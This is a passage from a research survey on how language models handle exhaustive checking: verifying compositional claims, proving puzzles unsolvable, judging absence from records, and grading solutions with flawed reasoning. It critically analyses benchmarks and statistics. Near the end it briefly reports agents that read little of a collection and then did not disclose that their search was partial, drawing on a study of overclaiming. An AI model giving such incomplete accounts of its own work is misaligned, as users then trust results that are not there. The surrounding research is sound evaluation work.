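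Gemini-3.0-Flash's five points, one for each prompt, fell along one smooth curve. From most permissive to strictest, the prompts were open-world with listing, open-world, plain, closed-world, and closed-world with listing. Stricter prompts reduced false acceptances but increased false rejections, and even under the strictest, the model was worse at rejecting compositional false claims than ordinary ones. Forced listing made the model more permissive under the open-world rule and stricter under the closed-world rule. In a small test where GPT-4o-mini checked its own answers, the plain prompt also fell between the two rules.

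Other work has found that a verifier's strictness shifts easily. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026), including an earlier round of audit and repair in the prompt made three models more lenient in all 15 combinations of model and wording. The experiment detected no gain in their ability to tell good from bad, though it could have missed a small one.

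Liu and colleagues also infer that model families differ in strictness rather than reasoning ability, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell on the same curve as Gemini-3.0-Flash. One pair of models is weak evidence for this, and their own results contain a counterexample. On all three benchmarks, o4-mini accepted more true claims and fewer compositional false ones than GPT-4o-mini, so the two can't be on the same curve. Models also differ in how well they do other kinds of checking. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests whether models can spot faulty citations. It reports the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0.5 for guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.927, GPT-5.4 scored 0.834, and the open models scored between 0.61 and 0.74.

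The result for forced listing matters more for exhaustive checking. If skipped conditions were the main problem, making the model list and check them all should have clearly improved its results. However, Gemini-3.0-Flash may have left the failing condition off its lists, and Liu and colleagues do not report how often it did. The model also listed the conditions, judged them and combined the verdicts in a single response. Junias and Pacheco had a program combine separate judgments, but even that brought no gain on "and", which is how a claim's conditions combine.

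In another study, models did better when asked separately whether the evidence conflicted. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave four models claims with evidence on both sides and allowed them to label such claims "conflicting". They still gave a one-sided verdict on 21.3% to 48.0% of 150 such claims. Xu then asked them, in a fresh conversation, whether the evidence was two-sided. Two of the four gave answers reliable enough to use, and these two recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the claims they had given one-sided verdicts. Breaking the claims into parts reduced the errors, but partly because the models began to call one-sided evidence conflicting. Nobody has independently checked the benchmark's "conflicting" labels.

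### Scoring the reasoning traces

Liu and colleagues also looked for the shortcut in the models' written reasoning about trial claims. A language model scored each piece of reasoning on four points: whether the tested model listed all the conditions, checked the less obvious ones, rejected a claim that went beyond the evidence, and reached a verdict that followed from the gaps it had noted. Total scores ranged from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more complete checking.

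| Model | Correct rejections | Wrong acceptances | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.3 | 64.3 | 88.0 |
| Gemini-3.0-Flash | 91.4 | 65.1 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.1 | 70.9 | 89.2 |

The average scores on compositional false claims rank the models in the same order as their accuracy does, which Liu and colleagues take as independent confirmation that more thorough checking makes a model more robust. But the averages depend on accuracy, because a model with more correct rejections has more high-scoring traces. If Gemini-3.0-Flash had rejected as many of these claims as GPT-5-mini did (84.7%), its average would have been 0.847 × 91.4 + 0.153 × 65.1 ≈ 87.4, almost the same as GPT-5-mini's.

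Part of the score gap between correct and wrong verdicts also comes from the scoring method, because two of the four points take the verdict into account. A person who scored 50 of the traces agreed only moderately with the model's scores, with an average rank correlation of 0.47. At best, the scores show that models write about fewer conditions when they wrongly accept a claim. This doesn't establish that they accepted the claim because they skipped a condition, since a model can check a condition without writing it down, and the prompt asked only for a brief explanation.

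### A structural limit or an uneven weakness

Liu and colleagues conclude that a structural bottleneck limits how well models combine evidence, and that instructions can't remove it. Training Qwen3-8B on such claims also made it reject more claims without improving its reasoning. The best evidence for a general problem is that all eight models did worse on all three benchmarks. The evidence is weakest for GPT-5.4, whose drops average 4.1 points with a margin of error of about 3 points, so the effect is probably real but small. It could arise solely because about 6% of the compositional false claims were in fact true, which is plausible given the TVmax example. But about a quarter of the claims would have to be true to explain Gemini-3.0-Flash's average drop of 18 points, and that is much less plausible.

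Part of the drop may come from how the claims read. On average, the models accepted true compositional claims more often than ordinary true claims. This suggests that they are more willing to accept compositional claims, whether true or false.

In some kinds of fact-checking, too, over-acceptance is not the usual error. The frontier models in *LiveFact* (2026) sometimes failed to reject false news claims, mostly by declining to commit themselves (16.55%) and very rarely by accepting the claim (0.22%). In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), Qwen3 labelled only 2 of 152 contradicted scientific claims as supported, while Mistral labelled 57 that way. Checking for completeness can even lead a model to withhold full support from a true claim. In one case from *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark of claims from peer review, GPT-5-mini gave only partial support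 to a correct claim about several compression techniques because it read the list of techniques as incomplete.

Newer models have become very good at spotting altered evidence. *SciTrue* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave models a claim with the original and a slightly altered version of a table or figure, and asked which version supported the claim. The best models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, chose correctly 97.7% of the time. Being stricter can't improve a model's score on this test, because the model has to accept exactly one version. The same design would work for compositional false claims, since each was derived from a true claim about the same evidence, and a model could be asked to choose between the two.

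## Showing that no solution exists

People can disagree about which conditions a scientific claim contains. Logic puzzles avoid that problem because they state every condition, need no outside knowledge and have answers that a program can compute. Some also require showing that no solution exists, the most demanding kind of exhaustive check.

### A formula that nothing satisfies

A satisfiability puzzle usually takes the form of a list of clauses, each of which joins yes/no variables or their negations with "or". An assignment sets every variable to true or false, and it satisfies the formula only if it makes every clause true. This formula has two variables and four clauses:

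1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

Two variables have four possible assignments, and each of them breaks one clause.

| x | y | Broken clause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| false | false | 1 |
| false | true | 2 |
| true | false | 3 |
| true | true | 4 |

The formula is therefore unsatisfiable. Without clause 4, setting both variables to true would satisfy it, so overlooking a single clause reverses the verdict.

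A refutation proves the same result without listing the assignments. If x is false, clause 1 requires y to be true and clause 2 requires it to be false. If x is true, clauses 3 and 4 contradict each other in the same way. If these four clauses were part of a formula with twenty variables, this argument would rule out all 1,048,576 assignments at once. But for some families of formulas, the shortest refutation of this kind grows exponentially with the size of the formula. Confirming a satisfying assignment, by contrast, takes only one pass through the clauses.

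### Three ways to go wrong

A model that fails on such a puzzle may have run out of tokens, made a mistake in an otherwise sound search, or stopped searching too soon. The small formula shows how these failures differ.

- A model that runs out of tokens is still working when it reaches its limit, so it gives no verdict or a guess.
- A model can plan to cover every case but make a mistake on the way. If it overlooks clause 4, it accepts "both true" and calls the formula satisfiable. If it receives only clauses 1 to 3 and invents clause 4, it calls a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.
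- A model that stops too soon might receive clauses 1 to 3, find that x can't be false, and answer "unsatisfiable" without trying x as true.

A model can wrongly conclude that no solution exists because it invented a clause or because it stopped checking cases too soon. Only stopping too soon is a failure of completeness, since a model that invents a clause can check every case and still be wrong.

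### MathConstraint

In *MathConstraint*, Pati, Li and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 329 puzzles of 39 types, such as placing queens on a chessboard or colouring a network. To make a puzzle, a program picks a type and size, writes the rules as formal constraints, and runs a solver to check whether a solution exists. It then states the puzzle in plain English. Of the puzzles, 228 are solvable and 101 are not. The researchers kept only puzzles that at least one of six leading models had failed, so the scores understate how well models do on such puzzles in general.

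When a model proposed a solution, the researchers added it to the constraints and ran the solver again. A "no solution" answer only had to match the solver's result, and the model did not have to prove it.

Without tools, GPT-5.5 gave the right verdict on 79.0% of all the puzzles, but its verified accuracy was 66.9% because on 40 puzzles it correctly said that a solution exists and then gave an invalid one. Its verified accuracy was 62% on solvable puzzles and 77% on unsolvable ones, which required only a verdict. Counting verdicts alone, it was right on about 80% of the solvable puzzles, so the difference in verified accuracy doesn't mean that it found the unsolvable ones easier.

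Each arrow in the table runs from accuracy without tools to accuracy with tools. The last three columns count errors made without tools, but leave out some failures, mainly answers that the grading program could not read.

| Model | Solvable (%) | Unsolvable (%) | Wrong verdicts | Invalid solutions | Ran out of tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 62 → 75 | 77 → 95 | 10 | 40 | 55 |
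| Grok 4.20 | 43 → 56 | 93 → 91 | 101 | 32 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46 → 70 | 64 → 79 | 18 | 51 | 31 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 43 → 61 | 56 → 77 | 36 | 82 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45 → 73 | 38 → 87 | 12 | 47 | 128 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 36 → 57 | 36 → 67 | 14 | 23 | 163 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19 → 66 | 17 → 80 | 75 | 175 | 16 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15 → 21 | 95 → 71 | 172 | 27 | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran without extended thinking, and gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model, ran at its default setting. The other six reasoned at length.

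For GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6, running out of tokens was the most common failure. When GPT-5.5 finished, its verdict was wrong in only 10 of 270 cases. The nominal limit of 16,384 tokens can't have applied equally to all models, because Qwen3.6-Plus wrote more than 50,000 on average. These counts don't show whether a larger budget would have led to the right answer.

At most half of Grok 4.20's "no solution" verdicts were right, although it scored 93% on unsolvable puzzles and almost never ran out of tokens. It got only about seven unsolvable puzzles wrong, so at least 94 of its 101 wrong verdicts must have been "no solution" for a puzzle that has one. The share of "no solution" verdicts that were right was little more than a third for gpt-oss-120b and at least 89% for GPT-5.5. The gpt-oss model wrote about 500 tokens per puzzle, which is far too few to rule out every possibility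 on most of them. Pati and colleagues read some of the models' answers and found cases in which a model had failed to find a solution and concluded that none existed, which is the benchmark's clearest sign of stopping too soon.

The mix of puzzles also rewards guessing. In one type, the model must find a large set of points in a network with no links between them, and 21 of the 22 puzzles are unsolvable. Always answering "no solution" would score 95% on these, the same score that Grok 4.20 and gpt-oss-120b got. GPT-5.5 scored 55%.

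Invalid solutions are a different kind of failure. Each one breaks at least one stated constraint, so checking the constraints individually would have exposed it. Unless the model knew it was guessing, it over-accepted its own answer. Among the models in the table, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no extended thinking, gave invalid solutions most often.

In the test with tools, models could run Python code, including standard solvers, for up to eight rounds. GPT-5.5's verified accuracy rose to 80.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 18.5% to 70.5%. GPT-5.5 ran out of tokens on 10 puzzles, down from 55, but it still gave 44 invalid solutions. A program does the exhaustive work here, so the scores mostly measure how well a model turns a puzzle into code.

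On an easier set of 266 puzzles, GPT-5.5 without tools scored 85% on solvable puzzles and 95% on unsolvable ones. The other reasoning models in the table scored between 85% and 92% on the unsolvable ones.

### Random formulas and the phase transition

Researchers can control the difficulty of a satisfiability puzzle more precisely by using random formulas. In 3-SAT, every clause joins three variables or their negations, and the difficulty depends mostly on the ratio of clauses to variables. As this ratio rises past about 4.267, or about 43 clauses for ten variables, random formulas abruptly change from almost always satisfiable to almost never satisfiable. Solvers need the most time near this phase transition, where they may have to search extensively before finding a solution or a contradiction. Solutions are plentiful at lower ratios, and contradictions appear quickly at higher ones.

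In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) tested five models on formulas from both sides of the transition. They presented some formulas as lists of clauses and others as menu puzzles, where the model had to choose dishes so that everyone at the table got something they liked or avoided something they disliked. The model had to give a valid choice or report that none existed.

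On the menu puzzles, accuracy fell to about 10% near the transition for GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3, which the study treats as ordinary language models. DeepSeek R1, the one large reasoning model in the main comparison, did better near the transition than the ordinary models did on easy formulas. The ordinary models also did better when more of the possible assignments were solutions, as one would expect if they were partly guessing. R1's accuracy hardly depended on this.

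R1's traces resembled a real search. It chose a variable, worked out what that choice forced, and went back to an earlier choice when it reached a contradiction. GPT-4o made one choice after another without going back. But R1 also made mistakes that a solver would not. It sometimes counted 47 of 48 clauses, or undid a choice and then continued as if it still held.

In one published trace, R1 called a satisfiable formula with ten variables unsatisfiable. It had left branches of the search unexplored and lost track of which variables it had set. Either fault could explain the wrong verdict, so traces like this one can't show which matters more. Hazra and colleagues read the traces by hand and do not report how common each fault was. Their formulas were small. A formula with ten variables has only 1,024 possible assignments, and R1 could write up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning.

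Newer reasoning models handle larger formulas, but the difficulty remains. In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-5, on more than 2,700 3-SAT formulas. Many models tended to call every formula satisfiable, which can earn a high score when most formulas are satisfiable. The researchers therefore built pairs of nearly identical formulas, one satisfiable and one not, and gave credit only when a model judged both correctly. A model that always answers "satisfiable" is right about half of these formulas but earns no credit.

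Reasoning models did clearly better than the others on the pairs, but the models' ability was very limited beyond about 25 variables. On 2-SAT, where each clause has only two parts, GPT-5, o1 and DeepSeek's reasoning model still scored very high with more than 50 variables. An unsatisfiable 2-SAT formula also rules out every assignment, but following forced consequences, as in the four-clause example, quickly reveals the contradiction. So these models can show that no solution exists when there is a short, systematic method, but they start to struggle when the search is long.

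Models also differ in which answer they fall back on. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B, which is not a reasoning model, called 88.3% of the unsatisfiable formulas satisfiable. On the combinatorial puzzles, Grok 4.20 and gpt-oss-120b tended instead to answer that no solution exists. A model can therefore score well on a set of only solvable or only unsolvable problems just by habitually giving one answer.

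### Invented constraints in graph colouring

The best evidence for mistakes in an otherwise sound search comes from graph colouring, which means colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. In *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, Heyman and Zylberberg (2025) gave six large reasoning models 500 networks, each with eight points to be coloured using four colours. Each prompt listed every link. One version of the prompt described numbered points, and another described friends who refuse to wear the same colour shirt.

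Error rates varied widely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got more than 10% of the colourable networks wrong in the mathematical version and more than 20% in the version about friends. OpenAI's o3-mini, at high reasoning effort, made only two errors in 5,000 answers. For almost every model, the most common error was saying that a colourable network could not be coloured.

A possible reason is that models sometimes referred in their traces to a link that was not in the prompt, and such a link adds a constraint. In the mathematical version, DeepSeek R1 wrongly answered "impossible" 39 times, and 33 of those answers would have been right if the invented links had existed. The same was true of 15 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 16 wrong "impossible" answers about friends. But it was true of only 17 of the 143 from Grok 3 Mini at low effort, so most of that model's errors need another explanation.

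A trace may not show how a model reached its answer, so Heyman and Zylberberg also tested the explanation without using traces. The models most often invented a link between the last two points, 6 and 7. The researchers generated 400 colourable networks that lacked this link but would become impossible to colour if it were added. They compared these with another 400 colourable networks that had the same numbers of links but were not chosen for this weakness. Almost all the models made more errors on the first set, which is hard to explain unless the invented link caused them.

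They also tested whether the models were simply bad at searching. Some networks are easy to colour one point at a time, while on others a solver usually has to go back and change earlier choices. If weak searching were the main problem, models should do worse on the second kind. But with the number of links held nearly constant, o1-mini and R1 did slightly better on it. The researchers couldn't explain this, but it counts against their earlier view that weak searching was the main cause.

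These results weaken the common inference that a model that wrongly reports "no solution" must have skipped some cases. It may have searched thoroughly through a puzzle that differs from the one in the prompt. The results also come from puzzles with small networks. When the researchers tried 12 points and six colours on o3-mini and Grok 3 Mini, both at high effort, the error rates were at most a few percent, but still well above those for eight points.

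### Combining several paths

An exhaustive check may also require a model to combine several partial answers. Suppose region A touches region B, and B partly overlaps region C. Then A and C could be apart, touch or partly overlap, or A could lie inside C. Suppose also that region D lies inside A, and D partly overlaps C. Then either A and C partly overlap or C lies inside A. Only partial overlap is consistent with both pairs of facts, so it must be the answer. A model that uses only one pair would have to guess.

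In *Large Language and Reasoning Models are Shallow Disjunctive Reasoners*, Khalid, Nourollah and Schockaert (2025) tested models on puzzles of this kind. The puzzles used eight possible relations between regions, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The prompt included a table of what follows from each pair of relations, so the models did not have to know these rules. Each path had nine links.

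| Number of paths | o3-mini on regions | o3-mini on time intervals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 78% |
| 2 | 48% | 44% |
| 3 | 30% | 30% |

The length of a path can't explain the fall, because o3-mini scored only 68% on regions with two paths of five links each. Errors accumulating across paths would explain only part of it. If the model followed each path correctly 90% of the time, independently, it would get all three right 73% of the time, not 30%. This comparison is rough because a puzzle with several paths also requires the model to track sets of possible relations and find the ones they share. Each score comes from only about 50 puzzles.

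OpenAI hides o3-mini's full chain of thought, so Khalid and colleagues examined two smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, with 7 and 14 billion parameters. These usually listed only a small share of the paths. The 7-billion-parameter model also wrote less when there were more paths, and its typical answer used less than half of the 8,192 tokens available. The token limit therefore can't explain the missing paths, which makes this the most direct evidence here of stopping too soon. But both models often scored no better than guessing, so they may not have known how to solve the puzzles. The researchers also found similar omissions in summaries of o3-mini's reasoning, though they read only some of the summaries.

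### Looking for a solution instead of a contradiction

A model can also fail because it searches in a way that cannot prove that no solution exists. In *The Tell-Tale Trace*, Sourav and Balwani (2026) tested five open models on satisfiability puzzles matched to each model's ability. Llama3-70B, which is not a reasoning model, was right on 53% of the satisfiable puzzles but only 16% of the unsatisfiable ones. It usually claimed that the unsatisfiable puzzles had a solution, and it rarely ran out of tokens on them. In the traces behind these wrong verdicts, the Llama and OLMo models kept proposing and checking assignments when they needed to split the puzzle into cases and look for contradictions.

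Every assignment for an unsatisfiable formula breaks at least one clause, so the models could have caught each false solution by checking the assignment they had proposed against every clause. This would not have required searching all the assignments.

The researchers then told Llama3-70B to split each puzzle into cases, follow the forced consequences and claim a solution only after checking a complete assignment. Its accuracy rose from 13.3% to 85.0%. The large gain suggests that the earlier score understated the model's ability. But these puzzles were all unsatisfiable, and the researchers scored only the verdict, not the argument for it. A prompt that made the model more likely to answer "unsatisfiable" would therefore have raised the score even if the model reasoned no better. Stricter prompts had a similar effect on Gemini-3.0-Flash, which rejected more scientific claims without judging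 them better.

*SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also changed how a model searched. The researchers gave Claude Haiku logic puzzles about who owns which pet or does which job, and a program responded to each of its deductions. The model solved 72% of the puzzles when the program only rejected contradictions, and all of them when the program instead pointed to the unknown with the fewest remaining options. The researchers conclude that the model's main problem was aimless searching, not wrong deductions. However, the program worked out the remaining options itself, so it did some of the elimination for the model. The test had only 14 puzzles, and each had exactly one solution, so the model never had to show that no solution existed.

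## Deciding that something is absent from a record

Unlike a logic puzzle, which states everything needed to solve it, a record may cover only part of what a question asks about. Suppose a user asks whether any paper at a conference, in any track, had "calibrated retrieval" in its title, and the list given to the model contains no such title. Whether the model can conclude that the answer is "no" depends on where the list came from. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce CROWN-QA, a benchmark from August 2026.

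| Source of the list | Correct answer |
| --- | --- |
| Top 20 results of a keyword search | unknown |
| Official index of all the conference's titles | no |
| Official index of the main track's titles | unknown |

The main-track index is complete, but the paper could have appeared in another track.

### When "not found" means "no"

Let S(q) be the scope of the question, meaning everything it asks about, and S(E) the scope of the evidence. If the evidence does not contain the item, "no" is justified only when both of these conditions hold:

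- The evidence is complete for S(E).
- S(q) ⊆ S(E), so the evidence covers everything the question asks about.

Otherwise the answer is "unknown". Under the second condition, a complete index of the whole conference can settle a question about the main track, but an index of only the main track can't settle one about the whole conference.

This rule is less strict than the closed-world assumption, which treats anything unsupported as false, as Liu and colleagues did with scientific claims. Database researchers call this compromise partial closed-world semantics, and the survey *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) covers it.

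Even if a record is complete, a failed search of it may not justify answering "no", because the search can miss things. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (2026) therefore distinguishes "not found in this retrieval" from absence in a view that has been shown to include every record that could match.

### Pairs that differ only in coverage

The main part of CROWN-QA consists of 2,500 pairs of synthetic examples about student records, grant eligibility, drug contraindications, legal rules and catalogues. Both examples in a pair have the same question and the same list of facts, which never includes the item asked about. They differ only in how they describe the list's coverage. In one example the coverage justifies answering "no", and in the other it doesn't, either because the list is partial (half of the pairs) or because it is complete for the wrong scope. A model that ignores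 coverage gives the same answer twice, so it gets exactly one of the two right.

The examples signal coverage in four ways:

- Explicit: the text says that the list is complete or partial.
- Paraphrased: the text conveys the same thing in other words, such as "the official registry of all" items of some kind.
- Implicit: only the type of source indicates coverage, such as a "master index" or a "highlights digest".
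- Adversarial: the text prominently mentions a complete source, but this does not establish that the list shown covers the question.

The benchmark uses three main measures:

- Over-closure rate = P(model answers "no" | correct answer is "unknown")
- Under-closure rate = P(model answers "unknown" | correct answer is "no")
- Paired sensitivity = P(model answers both examples in a pair correctly)

Models rarely got both examples in a pair wrong, so paired sensitivity is close to 100% minus the two error rates. A prompt that only makes a model more cautious, replacing one kind of error with the other, therefore does little to raise it.

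Min and colleagues tested three small models. Each cell in the table gives over-closure, under-closure and paired sensitivity, in percent.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 37 / 22 / 43 | 41 / 12 / 48 | 76 / 1 / 23 |
| Rule stated | 27 / 13 / 60 | 13 / 20 / 67 | 45 / 5 / 51 |
| Rule, chain of thought | 28 / 4 / 68 | 12 / 8 / 80 | 25 / 5 / 71 |
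| Rule, "unknown" if unsure | 13 / 31 / 57 | 12 / 22 / 66 | 31 / 7 / 62 |
| Rule, self-check | 9 / 42 / 49 | 17 / 13 / 70 | 52 / 2 / 47 |
| Certificate | 20 / 14 / 66 | 13 / 11 / 76 | 56 / 2 / 43 |
| Certificate, chain of thought | 25 / 4 / 72 | 18 / 7 / 76 | 40 / 2 / 58 |

For the self-check, the model received its first answer in a second call, with an instruction to revise it if necessary. This made Qwen much more cautious and Gemma less cautious, and both became worse at telling the two cases apart. For the certificate, the model had to write down what the question covered, what the evidence covered, and whether the evidence covered the whole question. Qwen and Haiku did better with the certificate than with a statement of the rule, but Gemma did not.

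Adding chain of thought to the rule raised paired sensitivity in all three models, so Min and colleagues are too pessimistic about it when they conclude that prompting redistributes errors instead of removing them. This result comes from prompted reasoning, though, not trained reasoning.

The conclusion fits the implicit cases better. With the rule and a chain of thought, the models got at least 95% of the explicit complete–partial pairs right and 97% of the paraphrased ones, but only 6% to 15% of the implicit ones. They usually answered "no" correctly for a source such as a master index, but also wrongly answered "no" for most digests, bulletins and activity feeds. So they could apply the rule when the text described the coverage, but often failed to infer that a source was selective. The certificates also suggest this, because when one was wrong, the first error was most often in the description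 of the evidence's coverage.

The implicit examples are slightly ambiguous. In the published pair, the master index and the highlights digest each "lists these paper titles", which doesn't rule out further titles. That might excuse answering "unknown" for the master index, but it can't excuse answering "no" for the digest.

### Real proceedings and drug labels

Min and colleagues built 533 sets of three examples from conference proceedings and drug labels to see whether the same errors occur with real text. The question in each set is whether an exact phrase appears in a source, and the phrase is absent from all three texts. One text covers the whole question, another fully covers a narrower scope, and the third is a selection. These sets are less tightly controlled than the synthetic pairs because the texts themselves differ.

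The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the proceedings, with the rule and a chain of thought.

| Titles shown | Correct answer | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All titles from both collections | no | 88.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| All titles from one collection | unknown | 99.6 | 98.1 | 93.6 |
| Some titles from both collections | unknown | 66.5 | 27.8 | 3.4 |

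The models nearly always noticed that a whole collection was missing, but Haiku and Gemma usually treated a selection of titles as the full list. They did much better on drug labels. One question was whether the "Warnings and Precautions" section of the label for atropine contains the phrase "Impaired Renal Function". Here the selection was the label's "Highlights", which include a statement that they are incomplete. With the same prompt, the models correctly answered "unknown" for 85% to 100% of the Highlights.

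### When the prompt states what is complete

On some tests, over-closure is not the usual error. In *ClosureBench*, Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi (2026) told models exactly which properties a record covered completely. In one example, a service may go into production if it has passed its tests and has approval. The record shows that it passed its tests but doesn't mention approval. The statement that it may go into production is therefore "false" if the record is complete for that permission and "unknown" if it isn't.

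DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5 always answered "unknown" correctly when the relevant property was incomplete. But when the prompt declared it complete, they correctly answered "false" only 50% to 62% of the time. Llama 4 Maverick, which is not a reasoning model, was right more than 99% of the time in both cases, so the task is clear enough and does not require long reasoning.

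The strongest models can follow stated rules of this kind. In *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) gave models small logic programs and told them which formal meaning of "not" to use. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question in the main test correctly, while three open models scored between 31% and 74% depending on the meaning. The models didn't have to infer coverage from the type of source, which was the hardest part of CROWN-QA.

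### Missing a fact that is there

A model can be right about a record's coverage and still overlook something in it. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, October 2026) reports a test of this. A program in Prolog, a logic programming language, consists of facts and rules. In one example, Alice may access a system if she has approval and training. Approval requires the system to be authorized and Alice to be verified, and so on down to plain facts.

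A query is unprovable if the program lacks even one fact it depends on, and provable otherwise. The program is the whole record, so no facts are recorded elsewhere. Each property also has only one rule, so the model never has to choose between ways to prove it, though it might have to with an unsatisfiable formula.

The test has 2,400 queries, half of them provable, with chains of up to 22 rules. The median program at the greatest depth has 6,381 facts and about 62,000 tokens. To make a query unprovable, the researchers replaced one object in a fact the proof needed, so the original fact was missing.

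All eight reasoning models did well on short chains, but beyond depth 10 most scored close to chance. The best, GPT-5.5, scored 67% at depth 20. As the chains got longer, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 increasingly answered "unprovable" whether or not a proof existed. GPT-5.5 did so to a lesser extent, while the Qwen3.5 models mostly ran out of tokens.

Running out of tokens can't explain why GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro drifted towards answering "unprovable". They could write up to 64,000 tokens but averaged fewer than 20,000 at every depth. That is less than a third of the length of the longest programs, so they probably didn't write out every step of the longest proofs, though they may have checked some facts without writing them down.

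### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

Al-Negheimish and colleagues also examined the reasons that models gave at depth 22. When GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected a provable query, the summary of its reasoning typically began correctly, then claimed that a necessary fact was missing when it was in the program. GPT-5.5 also gave 84 correct "unprovable" verdicts, for these reasons:

| Reason in the summary | Number of verdicts |
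| --- | --- |
| The fact that was really missing | 34 |
| Something else, which was provable | 21 |
| A vague or incomplete proof | 15 |
| No reasoning, only the answer | 14 |

In at least 21 cases, the stated reason was false even though the verdict was right. It is unclear whether the model reasoned correctly in the 29 cases with vague or no reasoning, because OpenAI shows only a summary of the chain of thought. The researchers also relied mainly on a language model to classify the reasons.

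A model can correctly judge a query unprovable even when its check fails. Suppose a proof needs 1,000 facts, and the model has an independent 0.1% chance of overlooking each one that is present. If all of them are present, it will overlook at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, and wrongly answer "unprovable". The same mistake produces the correct answer if some other fact really is missing. Accuracy on unprovable queries therefore can't show whether the model noticed the missing fact or overlooked one that was present.

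DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a more extreme case. It correctly rejected 91 of the 100 unprovable queries, but it also rejected 97 of the 100 provable ones, so its correct verdicts are no evidence that it could tell the two kinds apart. Only 11% of the traces for its correct rejections named the fact that was actually missing.

In another experiment, longer programs and deeper proofs each made errors more likely. Four open models averaged 99% on queries that only required looking up a fact in a very short program. In programs of about 2,600 tokens, they averaged 86% on such lookups and 68% on chains of depth 10.

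### Two ways to reach a wrong "no"

A more thorough search can find a fact that was overlooked in the record. Rereading won't fix over-closure, which is treating partial coverage as full, because that mistake is about what may lie outside the record. CROWN-QA can't detect overlooked items because the item is always absent, and the Prolog test can't detect over-closure because the program is always complete. Their error rates therefore can't show which mistake is more common in general.

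Models are especially likely to overlook an omission when the question doesn't say what to look for. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models were poor at detecting omitted text, even though reasoning models often wrote three times as many tokens as the document contained. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) had models compare clinical notes with transcripts of the consultations. Across eight judge setups, the models scored a note with added or altered content below its correct version 79% to 94% of the time. They did so for notes with an omission only 50% to 63% of the time, where 50% is chance. Listing the facts in the transcript and looking for each one in the note helped, but the better of two such methods flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions.

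Agents that search large collections can make both mistakes, because they have only partial evidence if they leave any documents unread. Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026), in *MExAS*, asked agents to find every matching document in collections from law, medicine, programming and fact-checking. On average, GPT-6.1-Sol found 63% of them, GPT-6-Astra 70% and Claude Opus 5.5 82%. The two GPT agents mostly wrote search rules and read only a small part of each collection. In one run, 98.9% of about 291,000 documents never appeared in GPT-6.1-Sol's context. When most of a matching document appeared in an agent's context, the agent returned it 91% of the time.

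*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on file review and found that failing to read material contributed far more to missed defects than overlooking something in material they had read. Agents reported a planted defect 83.2% of the time when all the evidence for it had appeared in their context, and 1.8% of the time otherwise.

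An agent can still disclose that its search was partial. In 184 of 200 runs, the GPT agents that Zhang and colleagues tested did not do this in their final messages. In 72 of 100 runs, Claude Opus 5.5 reported that its results might be incomplete, and in 27 others it mentioned some limitation.

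## Grading a solution whose answer is right but whose reasoning has a hole

A solution that skips a step is incomplete even if its answer is right, and most tests of verification don't show whether a model notices the gap. In *Variation in Verification*, for example, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge solutions to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logic, and counted a solution as correct whenever its final answer was right. A model can do well on such a test by solving each problem itself and comparing answers, without reading the steps.

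In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) built a dataset called VAIR ("valid answer, invalid reasoning") to test large reasoning models, and this method fails on it. They took correct solutions to mathematics problems, damaged the reasoning but kept the right answer, and asked the models to grade the result.

### Four flaws and two control sets

The problems come from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. Each of the 1,001 damaged solutions has one of four flaws:

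- Missing reasoning (228 solutions): the researchers deleted an essential step.
- Missing premises (258): they deleted a fact from the problem, which makes it unsolvable, but the solution still uses that fact.
- Shuffled reasoning (259): they put the steps in random order, so some steps use results that come later.
- Circular reasoning (256): Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, rewrote the solution so that it asserts the answer instead of deriving it.

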